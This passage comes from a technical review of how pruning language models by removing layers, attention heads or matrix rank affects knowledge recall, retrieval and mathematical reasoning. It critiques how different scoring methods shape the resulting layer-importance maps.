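| Random | 25.5 | 34.6 | 46.0 | 82.2 |

After healing, the randomly shortened model matches the full model on BoolQ but recovers only a little on MMLU, which agrees with the earlier finding that random deletion did clearly worse on MMLU in Llama 2 7B. The choice of layers still matters on other tests after healing, such as ARC-Easy, where the accuracy-based choice scored 83.8 and the random one 73.7. But the gap is widest on MMLU, the most knowledge-heavy test in the set. One possible reason is that a short fine-tuning run can teach a model how to handle yes-or-no questions about a passage, but cannot replace facts from dozens of academic subjects. Another is that the random sets included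 more layers that most tasks need. If the draws covered all 32 layers, about 70% would include at least one of the first two or last two, which almost every task needs.

The type of healing also matters. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on web text. Hinostroza and colleagues trained theirs on each task's training questions for up to ten passes and reported the score from whichever pass did best on the test set. This teaches the model the task as well as repairing the damage from deleting layers, which is why some shortened models were more accurate than the original, with one scoring 89.3 on BoolQ against the original's 82.0. Hinostroza and colleagues gave no score for a full model with the same fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy came from repair and how much from new learning.

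In a map made before healing, a fall in accuracy reflects both the missing update and the unfamiliar input to later layers. In a map made after healing, it reflects what a short period of training could not restore, which depends on the training data and duration. Even extensive healing may not fully restore long reasoning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their shortened Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics examples. The models that had lost two or three layers improved a great deal but remained far below the original, and the gap widened as they were allowed to reason for longer before answering.

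## Layer maps for knowledge, retrieval and mathematical reasoning

Block deletions suggested that reasoning depends more on deep layers than factual knowledge does, but they could not show which layer matters for which task. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time, mainly from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and mapped each task separately. They concluded that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. Layers are numbered from 0 below, so Llama 3.1 8B has layers 0 to 31 and Qwen3 8B has 0 to 35.

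### How the scoring method changes the map

Song and colleagues scored the same MMLU questions in three ways:

- Option likelihood compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable one as its choice.
- Continuation likelihood compares how probable each answer is, token by token, as a continuation of the question.
- Free generation lets the model write until it reaches a final answer, and checks that answer.

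Under both likelihood methods, removing a layer lowered accuracy mainly when it was one of the earliest. Under free generation, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The questions require the same facts under all three methods, so a layer map made with one method does not simply show where those facts are.

Likelihood scoring is lenient because the right answer only has to beat a few alternatives, even if the damaged model gives all of them a tiny probability. In free generation, a single bad token can spoil everything after it. If pruning creates a 1% chance of a ruinous error at each token, a one-token answer avoids such an error 99% of the time, but a 100-token answer does so only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

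Song and colleagues take the drops in score under free generation as evidence that middle and deep layers support multi-step reasoning and coherence. But the score would also drop if removing a layer only spoiled the format of the answer. The effect also seems to vary between models, since Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B kept its MMLU accuracy over a range of layer deletions even when it wrote out its reasoning.

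Scoring by letter and scoring by answer text can also give different maps. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one attention head in each of the last two. The shortened model still chose the right letter on 66% of MMLU questions. They then removed these two heads and compared MMLU with six tests of knowledge and common sense that score the text of the answer:

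| Heads kept in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU, scored by letter | Average of six tests, scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| One in each layer | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| Only the one in layer 17 | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| Only the one in layer 16 | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| Neither | 25.6 | 39.2 |

The head in layer 16 gathers the content of each option at the line break that ends it. The head in layer 17 then uses these summaries, giving the most weight to the one for the correct option. Because the second head depends on the first, removing either one reduces MMLU accuracy to chance.

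The stable scores in the last column are weak evidence that knowledge survived, because guessing would score about 33 on average and the shortened model was already close to that. The full model gives a fairer comparison. When Bick and colleagues disabled 20 of its retrieval heads, MMLU accuracy fell from 68.1% to 38.1%, while the text-scored average fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. MMLU maps therefore partly show where the model matches answers to letters.

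Similar problems arise when researchers rank components by how much their removal worsens the prediction of chosen tokens. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, used worked GSM8K solutions to rank the attention heads of four small models. One ranking was based on the tokens of the final answer and another on the reasoning before it. The reasoning usually states the answer already, so the model can predict the final tokens almost perfectly and the answer-based ranking has very little signal. When Mishra removed 40 of the 336 heads from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower with the answer-based ranking than with the reasoning-based one.

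### Maps for common sense, retrieval and mathematics

Song and colleagues report these drops in accuracy, where 1 is a perfect score. The GSM8K row is for Qwen3 8B and the others are for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Scoring | Largest drops | Layers with clear drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | Likelihood | 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the metric | Early |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Likelihood | 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the metric | Early and middle |
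| Key-value retrieval | Likelihood | 0.8 | First few |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Free generation | More than 0.5 | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |

Song and colleagues took their key-value retrieval task from Bick and colleagues. The prompt contains a made-up dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84", and the model has to give the value for one of the keys. Accuracy was nearly perfect as long as the earliest layers stayed in place.

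On GSM8K, the same layers of Qwen3 8B stood out whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. One of them, layer 6, is in the first fifth of the model, so even on this map reasoning is not confined to the deeper layers.

No removal changed MathQA accuracy much, but several made GSM8K accuracy collapse. This may be partly due to how well the full model does on each test, since a model that is only slightly better than guessing cannot lose much accuracy. But the two tests are also scored differently. In the table, removing early layers does the most damage only on likelihood-scored tasks, and removing deep layers causes large drops only under free generation. The apparent division between knowledge in shallow layers and reasoning in deep layers could therefore be partly a difference between scoring methods.

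Song and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. The evidence raised accuracy and reduced the damage from removing layers, especially middle and deep ones. Those layers may normally supply some of the facts, which the evidence replaces when the layers are removed. Alternatively, removing layers may do less damage whenever questions are easier.

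### The layers that mathematics depends on

A fairer comparison would use free generation for both facts and mathematics, as Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) did in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They disabled each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) in turn by setting its weights to zero, then tested the models on 1,000 GSM8K problems, the 500 harder problems of MATH500 and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

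Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced math accuracy by 60% to 80%. These layers stood out at all five difficulty levels and in all seven subject areas of MATH500. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%, and no layer was critical. That range presumably excludes the earliest layers, because the models could not write coherent text without them.

The critical layers matter much more for mathematics than for recalling facts, based on a comparison with TriviaQA as a specificity control. The comparison is imperfect because a TriviaQA response counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, while a mathematics response needed the right final result. Nepal and colleagues did not run a separate random removal, but they removed each layer in turn, so the other layers provide comparisons of equal size. The flat TriviaQA map is compatible with both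 distributed and redundant storage of facts.

The damaged models often used a sensible method but made arithmetic mistakes. One problem was to find how long it takes to read 120 pages at 0.4 pages per minute. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly set up the problem as 120 divided by 0.4 but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), from the same group, tested arithmetic separately with 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B caused large drops in performance even though the model did not have to write out any reasoning. The long answers in GSM8K therefore cannot fully explain the collapse.

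Summarising news articles served as another control in the tests that removed single layers. Summary quality mostly held up, and the text from Qwen and Llama remained largely fluent around the layers where their mathematics scores dropped sharply. But some of the same layers mattered for programming. Without layer 23, Qwen made many more errors in matching brackets, so that layer is specific to mathematics compared with trivia or summaries, but not compared with code.

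Nepal and colleagues also disabled the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately. Both parts contributed to the drop at Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, but almost all of the drop at Llama's layer 18 came from the MLP.

The researchers looked for an explanation by grouping similar token vectors after each layer and comparing the groups with those after layer 0. The groups changed most around the critical layers on mathematics text and hardly changed on trivia. The researchers suggest that the critical layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. However, they used only one long prompt for each task and describe the analysis as exploratory. The difference might come from the mixture of words, digits and symbols in mathematics text.

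### Retrieval heads and reasoning heads

Song and colleagues tried to narrow these effects down to single attention heads. They began with retrieval in an older model, LLaMA-1 7B, because its accuracy fell after the removal of some middle layers as well as the first two. They removed the heads of layers 8 and 10 one at a time. Removing any one head in layer 8 lowered accuracy by at most 0.05, and the effects in layer 10 were smaller. Some heads evidently matter more than others, but such small drops are weak evidence that retrieval depends on a few of them.

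Bick and colleagues found much larger effects in the full Llama 3.1 8B. With 20 dictionary entries, the intact model was right 85.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gathering head in layer 16 and to 62% without the head in layer 17 that combines the results. The layer 17 head became more important as the dictionary grew. Song and colleagues' map shows almost no effect from removing either layer. Their test was probably easier, since the intact model was almost always right. Other heads may also have been able to do what the removed ones did.

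Song and colleagues report their largest single-head effect in layer 35 of Qwen3 8B. Removing any one of certain heads in that layer lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 0.6, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. Heads that share a key-value head had similar effects, which suggests that the shared part is important. Song and colleagues call the heads with large effects "reasoning heads", but they did not test whether removing them harms other tasks. Layer 35 is the last layer, so its heads can affect only the final MLP and the choice of the next token. Formatting the answer or ending the output would fit this position at least as well as reasoning would.

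They also report reasoning heads in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The accuracy drops were about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30. If the test used all 1,319 GSM8K problems, an accuracy near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.013. The two smaller drops could easily be noise, especially since each is the largest of the 32 heads' drops in its layer.

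Even a very large drop in accuracy after removing one head needs to be compared with the effect of removing others. Mishra found one head whose removal reduced GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4% in a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. As a check, Mishra removed three randomly chosen heads from early layers, one at a time. Removing two of them had almost no effect, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points. Mishra draws no conclusion from this small test, which did not distinguish a loss of reasoning from a breakdown in answer format.

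The best evidence for specialised heads comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They disabled about 100 random sets of heads and measured GSM8K accuracy each time. They then used regression to estimate each head's contribution, assuming that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Disabling the top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 60.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B. The average score on HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU fell by only about one point in both models.

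Those four control tests are multiple-choice and GSM8K is not, so the heads might be needed for writing long answers rather than for mathematics. This is unlikely, because removing the same five heads from Llama 3.1 8B also lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Two of the heads, in layers 15 and 16, accounted for 35 points of the GSM8K drop. Earlier research found that these two heads attend to the numbers in a calculation. Layer 15 is also one of the critical layers that Nepal and colleagues identified in this model.

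The heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient, because the model did badly when Bair and colleagues kept them and disabled most of the others. It is also unclear how general the specialisation is. Mishra tried to isolate reasoning-specific heads by subtracting each head's importance for other text from its importance for reasoning. The resulting ranking differed from the ordinary importance ranking about as much as it changed when Mishra recalculated it on other data, so the heads that mattered for reasoning were largely the ones that mattered in general. The two studies used different models and different measures of general ability, which may explain the disagreement.

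### The map after further training

Nepal and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions that developers had trained further by instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or distillation (training on a stronger model's output). The same layers remained critical for mathematics in all of them, even though further training generally made the models better at it.

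Further training could improve reasoning by building new mechanisms or by making better use of those the base model already has. If it had built mechanisms in new places, the critical layers should have moved. Their stability suggests that pre-training had already established much of the structure. It also means that a map of the base model is a useful guide to models trained from it, and that the critical layers are not an artifact of one test run.

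Song and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers, but their maps show only a modest change. Both Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version lost 0.6 or more in GSM8K accuracy when certain shallow or middle layers were removed. The distilled model was slightly more robust to losing deeper layers.

They also exchanged the attention output matrices of the two models. Putting a base model's matrix into one layer of the distilled model lowered accuracy by at most 0.06, so in most layers the two versions of the matrix are nearly interchangeable. Replacing the matrices in the first few layers together lowered accuracy by up to 0.4. Distillation may have made important changes in those layers, or matrices from different models may work badly together. Both results are consistent with the finding that the most critical layers stay the same.

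A layer can remain critical while the heads inside it change. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits for mathematics problems before and after further training. After distillation, about two thirds of the heads and all of the MLPs in the base model's circuit remained, but many new heads were added. Fine-tuning on worked solutions also added many heads, while reinforcement learning added few.

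It is less certain that the new heads improve reasoning. Disabling some of them in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling the new heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

### Do the early layers store knowledge?

Song and colleagues infer that knowledge is concentrated in shallow layers from the damage caused by removing early layers. Their own key-value test gives a strong reason to doubt this, because removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.8 even though stored facts couldn't help with the task. The test uses a made-up dictionary, and the prompt supplies everything the model needs. A large drop in accuracy after removing an early layer is therefore not evidence that the layer stored facts.

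*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) had already shown that early layers matter for almost any text. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the effect on next-token prediction. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the first two. The swap kept all the model's weights, so the damage came from changing the order of computation rather than from losing stored information. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without that layer, every later layer receives input unlike any it received in training.

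One job of the early layers is to assemble words from pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Llama 2 7B by splitting ordinary words in two, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The model often built a vector for the second piece that closely matched the one for the whole word, but sometimes it failed. They used activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another. Copying layer 1's attention output from a successful word into a failed one with the same ending moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word. A similar test on ordinary two-word phrases gave only about 6%, so the effect is largely specific to assembling words.

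Layer 1's MLP then combines this signal with the second piece. Disabling this MLP lowered the similarity between the split word and the whole word from 0.95 to 0.78, while disabling any MLP beyond layer 3 left it above 0.93. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, always within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. A model that cannot combine word pieces into words will do badly on trivia, dictionary and mathematics tasks.

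Single heads in the first two layers can be just as important. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and exclude them from their task-specific results. Removing one from layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B lowered average accuracy by 81 percentage points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on the general tests. The model then often repeated itself or produced meaningless output.

Early layers may also store some facts. To show this by removing components, an experimenter would have to find one in an early layer whose loss destroys factual recall but leaves key-value retrieval and ordinary writing intact. Neither Song and colleagues nor Nepal and colleagues report such a component.

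## Whether knowledge that disappears after pruning has been erased

A pruned model that answers a question wrongly may have lost the information it needs, or may still hold it but fail to produce the right answer. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, called the first possibility forgotten knowledge and the second displaced knowledge. To distinguish them, they repaired compressed models either by training small added matrices or by training a prompt with the model's weights unchanged. The prompts worked about as well as the matrices, which they took as evidence of displacement. But in the pruned models the best repairs raised accuracy by only about 0.37% on average, which is too little to settle the question.

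Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, took a more direct approach and followed individual questions through pruning.

### The same questions before and after pruning

Wen and colleagues removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, an unstructured method that scores each weight by its size and the activity of its inputs. They tested the model on 200 questions in each of nine languages. Because they used English text to choose which weights to remove, accuracy in free answering fell much less in English (1.1 percentage points) than in Swahili (21.3).

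Every prompt contained a passage and a question about it. The researchers asked each question in two main formats:

- In free answering, the model wrote a short answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.
- In multiple choice, the researchers compared the likelihoods of the right answer and three wrong ones. The wrong options were answers to other questions in the same language.

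They then kept only the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in free answering and when choosing from a list. If pruning had erased an answer, the pruned model should usually fail in both formats. If pruning had only demoted the answer below other possible answers, the model should fail in free answering but still choose the correct answer from a list.

Asked "When were the Azores discovered?", the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The pruned model still chose the right option in multiple choice, and the first token of the right answer ranked third among its possible next tokens. Wen and colleagues present this as a typical demotion. The scoring is also strict, since it counts the pruned model's answer as wrong when it is true but less precise.

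Pruning left 12% of the answers in English recognisable to the model but no longer producible, compared with 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Guessing cannot explain this because, with four options, it would leave three answers that the model could neither recognise nor produce for every one that it could still recognise. Few answers were lost in both ways.

The list also did more than show the model what an answer should look like. In a version where the model saw a list and then wrote its answer, accuracy was 75.8% if the list included the right answer and 42.2% if it contained only wrong ones, compared with 46.9% with no list. Replacing the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer made little difference to the share of answers the model could recognise but not produce.

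### Near misses, repeated attempts and one worked example

For these recognisable-only answers, the correct first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed. For most of the answers lost in free answering, the correct first token therefore still ranked near the top. However, the first token may contain little of the answer. In the Azores example it is presumably "Around", and a high rank for that word does not show that the model can still supply the date.

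On 100 questions per language, pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions for which at least one of ten randomly sampled complete answers was right barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Pruning had mostly changed which answer greedy decoding produced, and the model could still produce the right one through sampling.

The ten-sample figure is an upper bound on useful accuracy, because a user would not know which of the ten answers to trust. It can also stay almost the same when pruning has done considerable damage. If the chance of a right answer on each attempt fell from 60% to 30%, the chance of at least one success in ten would fall only from almost 100% to 97%.

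Wen and colleagues separately examined the 560 questions that the pruned model failed under greedy decoding. Drawing ten samples per question recovered the right answer for 30.2% of them. The average across five repetitions of the sampling was 31.4%, compared with 19.5% for the questions the intact model failed. The intact model probably failed many of the 560 questions too, so the remaining 70% don't measure what pruning erased.

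Finally, they added one solved example to the prompt, with a different passage and question. This sharply reduced the difference in accuracy between the intact and pruned models in three of these four languages:

| Language | Answers that became recognisable only | Accuracy gap without an example | Accuracy gap with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 points | 3.5 points |
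| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 points | 7.5 points |

The example did not contain the answer, so it could not have supplied a missing fact. It may have helped by clarifying the expected style of answer, which would also suggest that the model had trouble producing the answer.

Bengali does not fit the pattern well. It had the largest share of recognisable-only answers, but one example closed little of the gap, and ten samples recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures, compared with 59% in Swahili. Evidently, a model that can pick an answer from a list cannot always be easily led to produce it. Wen and colleagues suggest that pruning may cause more real loss in languages that the tokenizer handles poorly.

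### How far the result extends

The passage in the prompt limits what we can conclude from these results about stored facts. The model could read the date of the Azores' discovery there without having it in its weights. The wrong options came from other questions and would often be missing from the passage, so the model could also recognise the right option by matching it to the text.

Reading and recall also respond differently to pruning. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) measured how many scattered weights they could remove from models with 13 to 33 billion parameters before accuracy fell more than 5% below its original level. The models could lose about 30% of their weights when answering trivia questions without a passage, and 50% to 60% when given a passage that contained the answer. Wen and colleagues removed 50%, so they may have tested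 the more robust ability. The failure of recall at lower levels of pruning does not prove erasure either, since the models had to write the answers. Repeating the paired test without passages would help separate the two explanations.

The result also varies with the model. Mistral 7B and the smaller Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern as Qwen3-8B. But within the Qwen3 family, only the 8B and 14B models clearly lost more accuracy in free answering than in multiple choice. The smaller Qwen3 models lost at least as much in multiple choice, after adjustment for the different starting accuracies. Wen and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less redundancy, but they did not test this.

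Most importantly for layer maps, the pruning was unstructured, so extending the result to deleted layers is an inference. A layer that loses half its weights may still compute a rough version of its usual update, whereas a deleted layer contributes nothing.

### Evidence from removing whole components

The closest structured comparison comes from He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*. They removed either eight MLPs or eight attention parts from Mistral 7B and tested it on MMLU and on NQ-Open, which asks for short written answers to factual questions without a passage:

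| Parts removed | MMLU | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 27.9 |
| Eight attention parts | 62.0 | 20.9 |
| Eight MLPs | 59.1 | 2.0 |

Taken alone, the NQ-Open score would suggest that the eight MLPs held most of the model's facts, and the MMLU score that they held very few. The tests use different questions, and MMLU partly measures letter-matching, so they cannot show whether the model could still recall the same facts in one format but not the other. In a similar experiment, Qwen2.5 7B wrote repetitive nonsense after losing eight MLPs, and a model in that condition could not state a fact even if it still held it.

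He and colleagues explain the difference between the formats by how pruning changes the scores that the model gives to tokens. They estimate the shift in its output as

KL(p‖q) ≈ Varₚ(Δz) / (2T²)

Here p and q are the probabilities of the next token before and after pruning, and KL measures how far apart they are. Δz is the change in each token's score, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The variance weights each token by its original probability. Raising every score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Uneven changes among the most likely tokens have the largest effect. Multiple choice compares only a few option tokens, and the researchers found that these usually ranked lower, where the probabilities shifted less. When the model answers freely, an uneven change can make a wrong token the most likely one.

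Memorised text can test what a model has stored, because the model can't copy the answer from its prompt. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave GPT-2 XL the first 16 tokens of sequences from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 16 exactly. They then removed 729 of its 1,200 attention heads, choosing heads whose removal would preserve its prediction of Wikipedia text. The number of sequences it reproduced fell from 5,590 to 315, even though that prediction improved slightly.

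A sequence fails this test if a single token is wrong, so the result may not mean that the text was erased. If each token independently had an 84% chance of remaining correct, only about 6% of the sequences would survive (0.84¹⁶), which is close to the observed share. On memorised text, the top token's lead over the runner-up also roughly halved, as we would expect if the correct tokens had been demoted. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that sampling might still recover the text, but they did not try it. Removing random sets of the same number of heads left even fewer sequences intact, 140 on average, and badly damaged ordinary prediction. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the model stored the text in the chosen heads.

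Repeated sampling does not always restore the performance of a model that has lost layers. Wang and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used, and sampled up to 32 solutions for each AIME 2024 problem. With two or more layers removed, the model performed much worse than the intact one even with 32 attempts per problem. This result concerns long reasoning more than the recall of facts.

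### Which parts of a task fail first

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which part of an answer went wrong. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (September 2026), Zhang, Lange and colleagues examined this with structured pruning on a narrow task, turning requests into commands for household devices. They divided each command into four parts. For "dim the bedroom light to 50", the operation is "set", the device is the bedroom light, the argument is brightness and the value is 50.

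The researchers used four Qwen models. Three were dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The fourth was a mixture-of-experts model, in which many smaller networks, called experts, replace each MLP, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The researchers removed 10% to 50% of each dense model by deleting layers, narrowing them, or both. They removed 10% to 90% of the experts from the fourth model. They then healed every pruned model on about 50,000 smart-home examples and tested it on more than 19,500 requests.

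At 10% pruning, seven of the eight combinations of dense model and pruning method lost less than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, but accuracy fell steeply at higher levels. The mixture-of-experts model lost only 0.37 points with 70% of its experts removed. These pruning percentages are not directly comparable, because the router still selected eight experts for each token, so the model stored far fewer weights but used about as many at each step as before. Its average accuracy was stable, but on HomeBench, one of the three datasets, 14.1% of the requests switched between success and failure at least once across the pruning levels.

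In the dense models, specific details suffered more than the general form of the command. At 50% pruning, these were the average losses in accuracy:

| General part | Loss | Specific part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 21.1 points | Device | 24.2 points |
| Argument | 14.5 points | Value | 20.7 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning removes specificity before intent. But all four parts were badly damaged by this stage, and the difference between operation and device is small. Operations and arguments are also few and recur throughout the healing examples, so a damaged model can relearn or guess them more easily. The prompt lists the devices and their allowed values, so a wrong device is a failure to use supplied information and only weak evidence about facts stored in the weights.

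Some of the collapse came from the model refusing more valid requests. The intact Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of valid HomeBench requests. Removing half of the model raised this to 56.2% when the pruning deleted a block of layers chosen by angular distance, and to 80.8% when it narrowed the layers. A refusal is a single, general response, while a valid command needs several correct details. A model that refuses may still be able to identify the right device, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this with a list of options.

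Whether pruning damages detailed knowledge before general behaviour depends on the pruning method and the test as well as the model. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra (2025) removed 40% of the MLP neurons from Llama 3.2 1B. The model's scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell, but its instruction-following score rose from 10.4% to 15.2%. This depended on the rule for choosing neurons, since removing only 10% by any of three other rules badly damaged the model. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found that unstructured pruning of Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda harmed instruction-following more than multiple-choice knowledge.

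### When a collapse is evidence of erasure

A pruned model that can no longer answer open-ended questions correctly may still hold the knowledge. The evidence for erasure is stronger if the model also fails to pick the right answer from a few options, and if neither prompting nor further training restores its performance.

Arithmetic comes close to meeting this standard. The first-token test by Shrestha and colleagues allowed only the ten digits as answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58%. A version with half its layers removed scored 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and its arithmetic did not recover even after distillation on about 94 billion tokens and further fine-tuning. Demotion in free answering cannot explain this result. But the result does not show that the deleted layers stored the rules of arithmetic, for the same reason as in the serial toy model.

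Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much knowledge survives pruning. von Rad and colleagues concluded that compression largely preserves factual recall, because Llama 3.1 8B kept about 84% of its score on knowledge tests after losing half its weights. All of those tests were multiple-choice, and the figure does not correct for guessing. On MMLU, the model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, so it kept 66% of its original score but only 43% of its original accuracy above chance.

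If a model recalled a fact again without being retrained on it, that would be better evidence that the fact was still stored. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on new facts, their recall of old facts collapsed and later recovered, although the training never repeated the old facts. A pruning experiment could test for the same recovery by healing the model only on text that omits the facts it stopped recalling. Healing on ordinary web text is less conclusive, because the model may relearn those facts from it.

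## Sensitivity of individual weight matrices

Deleting a layer removes several weight matrices at once. GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, has six in each layer: the query, key, value and output matrices of attention, and the input and output matrices of the MLP. Models with a gated MLP have seven. An experimenter can locate critical components more precisely by weakening one matrix at a time.

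### Reducing the rank of one matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, gave an early demonstration, using a method they call layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. It does not delete rows or columns. It first rewrites a matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices, called its singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input points along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and produces an output along another direction, u. The terms are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the number of non-zero terms is the rank of the matrix. LASER keeps the first few terms and drops the rest.

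For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has singular values 4 and 2. Its first term is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and its second has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The table compares dropping the second term with deleting the second output entry:

| Input | Full matrix | First term only | Second output deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
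| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |

Rank reduction preserves the direction (1, 1) and removes the direction (1, −1), but both output entries stay in use. Deletion removes one output entry and leaves the other unchanged. We can therefore attribute an effect of deletion to a particular neuron or head, whereas we attribute an effect of rank reduction to a direction that may involve every neuron in the layer.

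For each dataset, Sharma and colleagues searched over the type of matrix, the layer and the fraction of the rank to keep. They chose the best setting using 20% of the questions and tested it on the other 80%.

### Which matrices tolerated or benefited from reduction

The most detailed results are for GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of factual statements to complete, such as one about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Removing most of the attention matrices' rank had little effect on the model's loss. Reducing the rank of the MLP matrices hurt performance in the early layers but improved the answers from about layer 20 onward, most of all for the input matrix. The best single change kept 1% of the rank of the last layer's MLP input matrix, about 40 of 4,096 terms, and raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% without any training.

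Sharma and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words. These are some of the accuracies before and after the best reduction:

| Test | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 17.3 → 19.3 |
| WikidataQA (facts from Wikidata) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 | 28.0 → 30.7 |
| HotPotQA (harder open questions) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 6.1 → 6.7 |
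| Gender of a biography's subject | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 87.5 → 93.7 |

GPT-J's gain on CounterFact may be partly due to the scoring. The model had to give the answer as its next token, and on the questions that rank reduction corrected, the intact model had often produced a common word such as "the". Such a word can begin a correct answer, as in "a native speaker of the Dutch language". Llama 2 was marked correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to ten generated tokens, which may be why it gained only two points. But GPT-J was also allowed ten tokens on WikidataQA and gained 14 points, so the scoring can't explain the whole effect.

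The largest gain in the table was on a task that requires no stored facts about the person, because the prompt contains the biography. GPT-J's accuracy rose by almost 27 points even though its loss on the right answers also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. Rank reduction may only have corrected a bias towards one of the two answers. An improvement after reduction is therefore weak evidence that the matrix had been obscuring a fact.

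The best layer to reduce also varies by model. Llama 2's best reductions were between layers 24 and 30 on all eight datasets, and most of GPT-J's were also in late layers. But RoBERTa's best reduction was in one of its first four layers on five of the eight datasets. The benefit of reducing late MLPs may be specific to models that generate text from left to right, but the evidence comes from only two such models.

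### What the discarded terms held

To see what LASER had removed, Sharma and colleagues kept only the small terms of the matrix and tested GPT-J on questions it had answered correctly only after the reduction. The model then gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. In their example, the prompt "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of", GPT-J answers "the" with the full matrix, "French" with only the small terms, and "Dutch", which is correct, with only the large terms.

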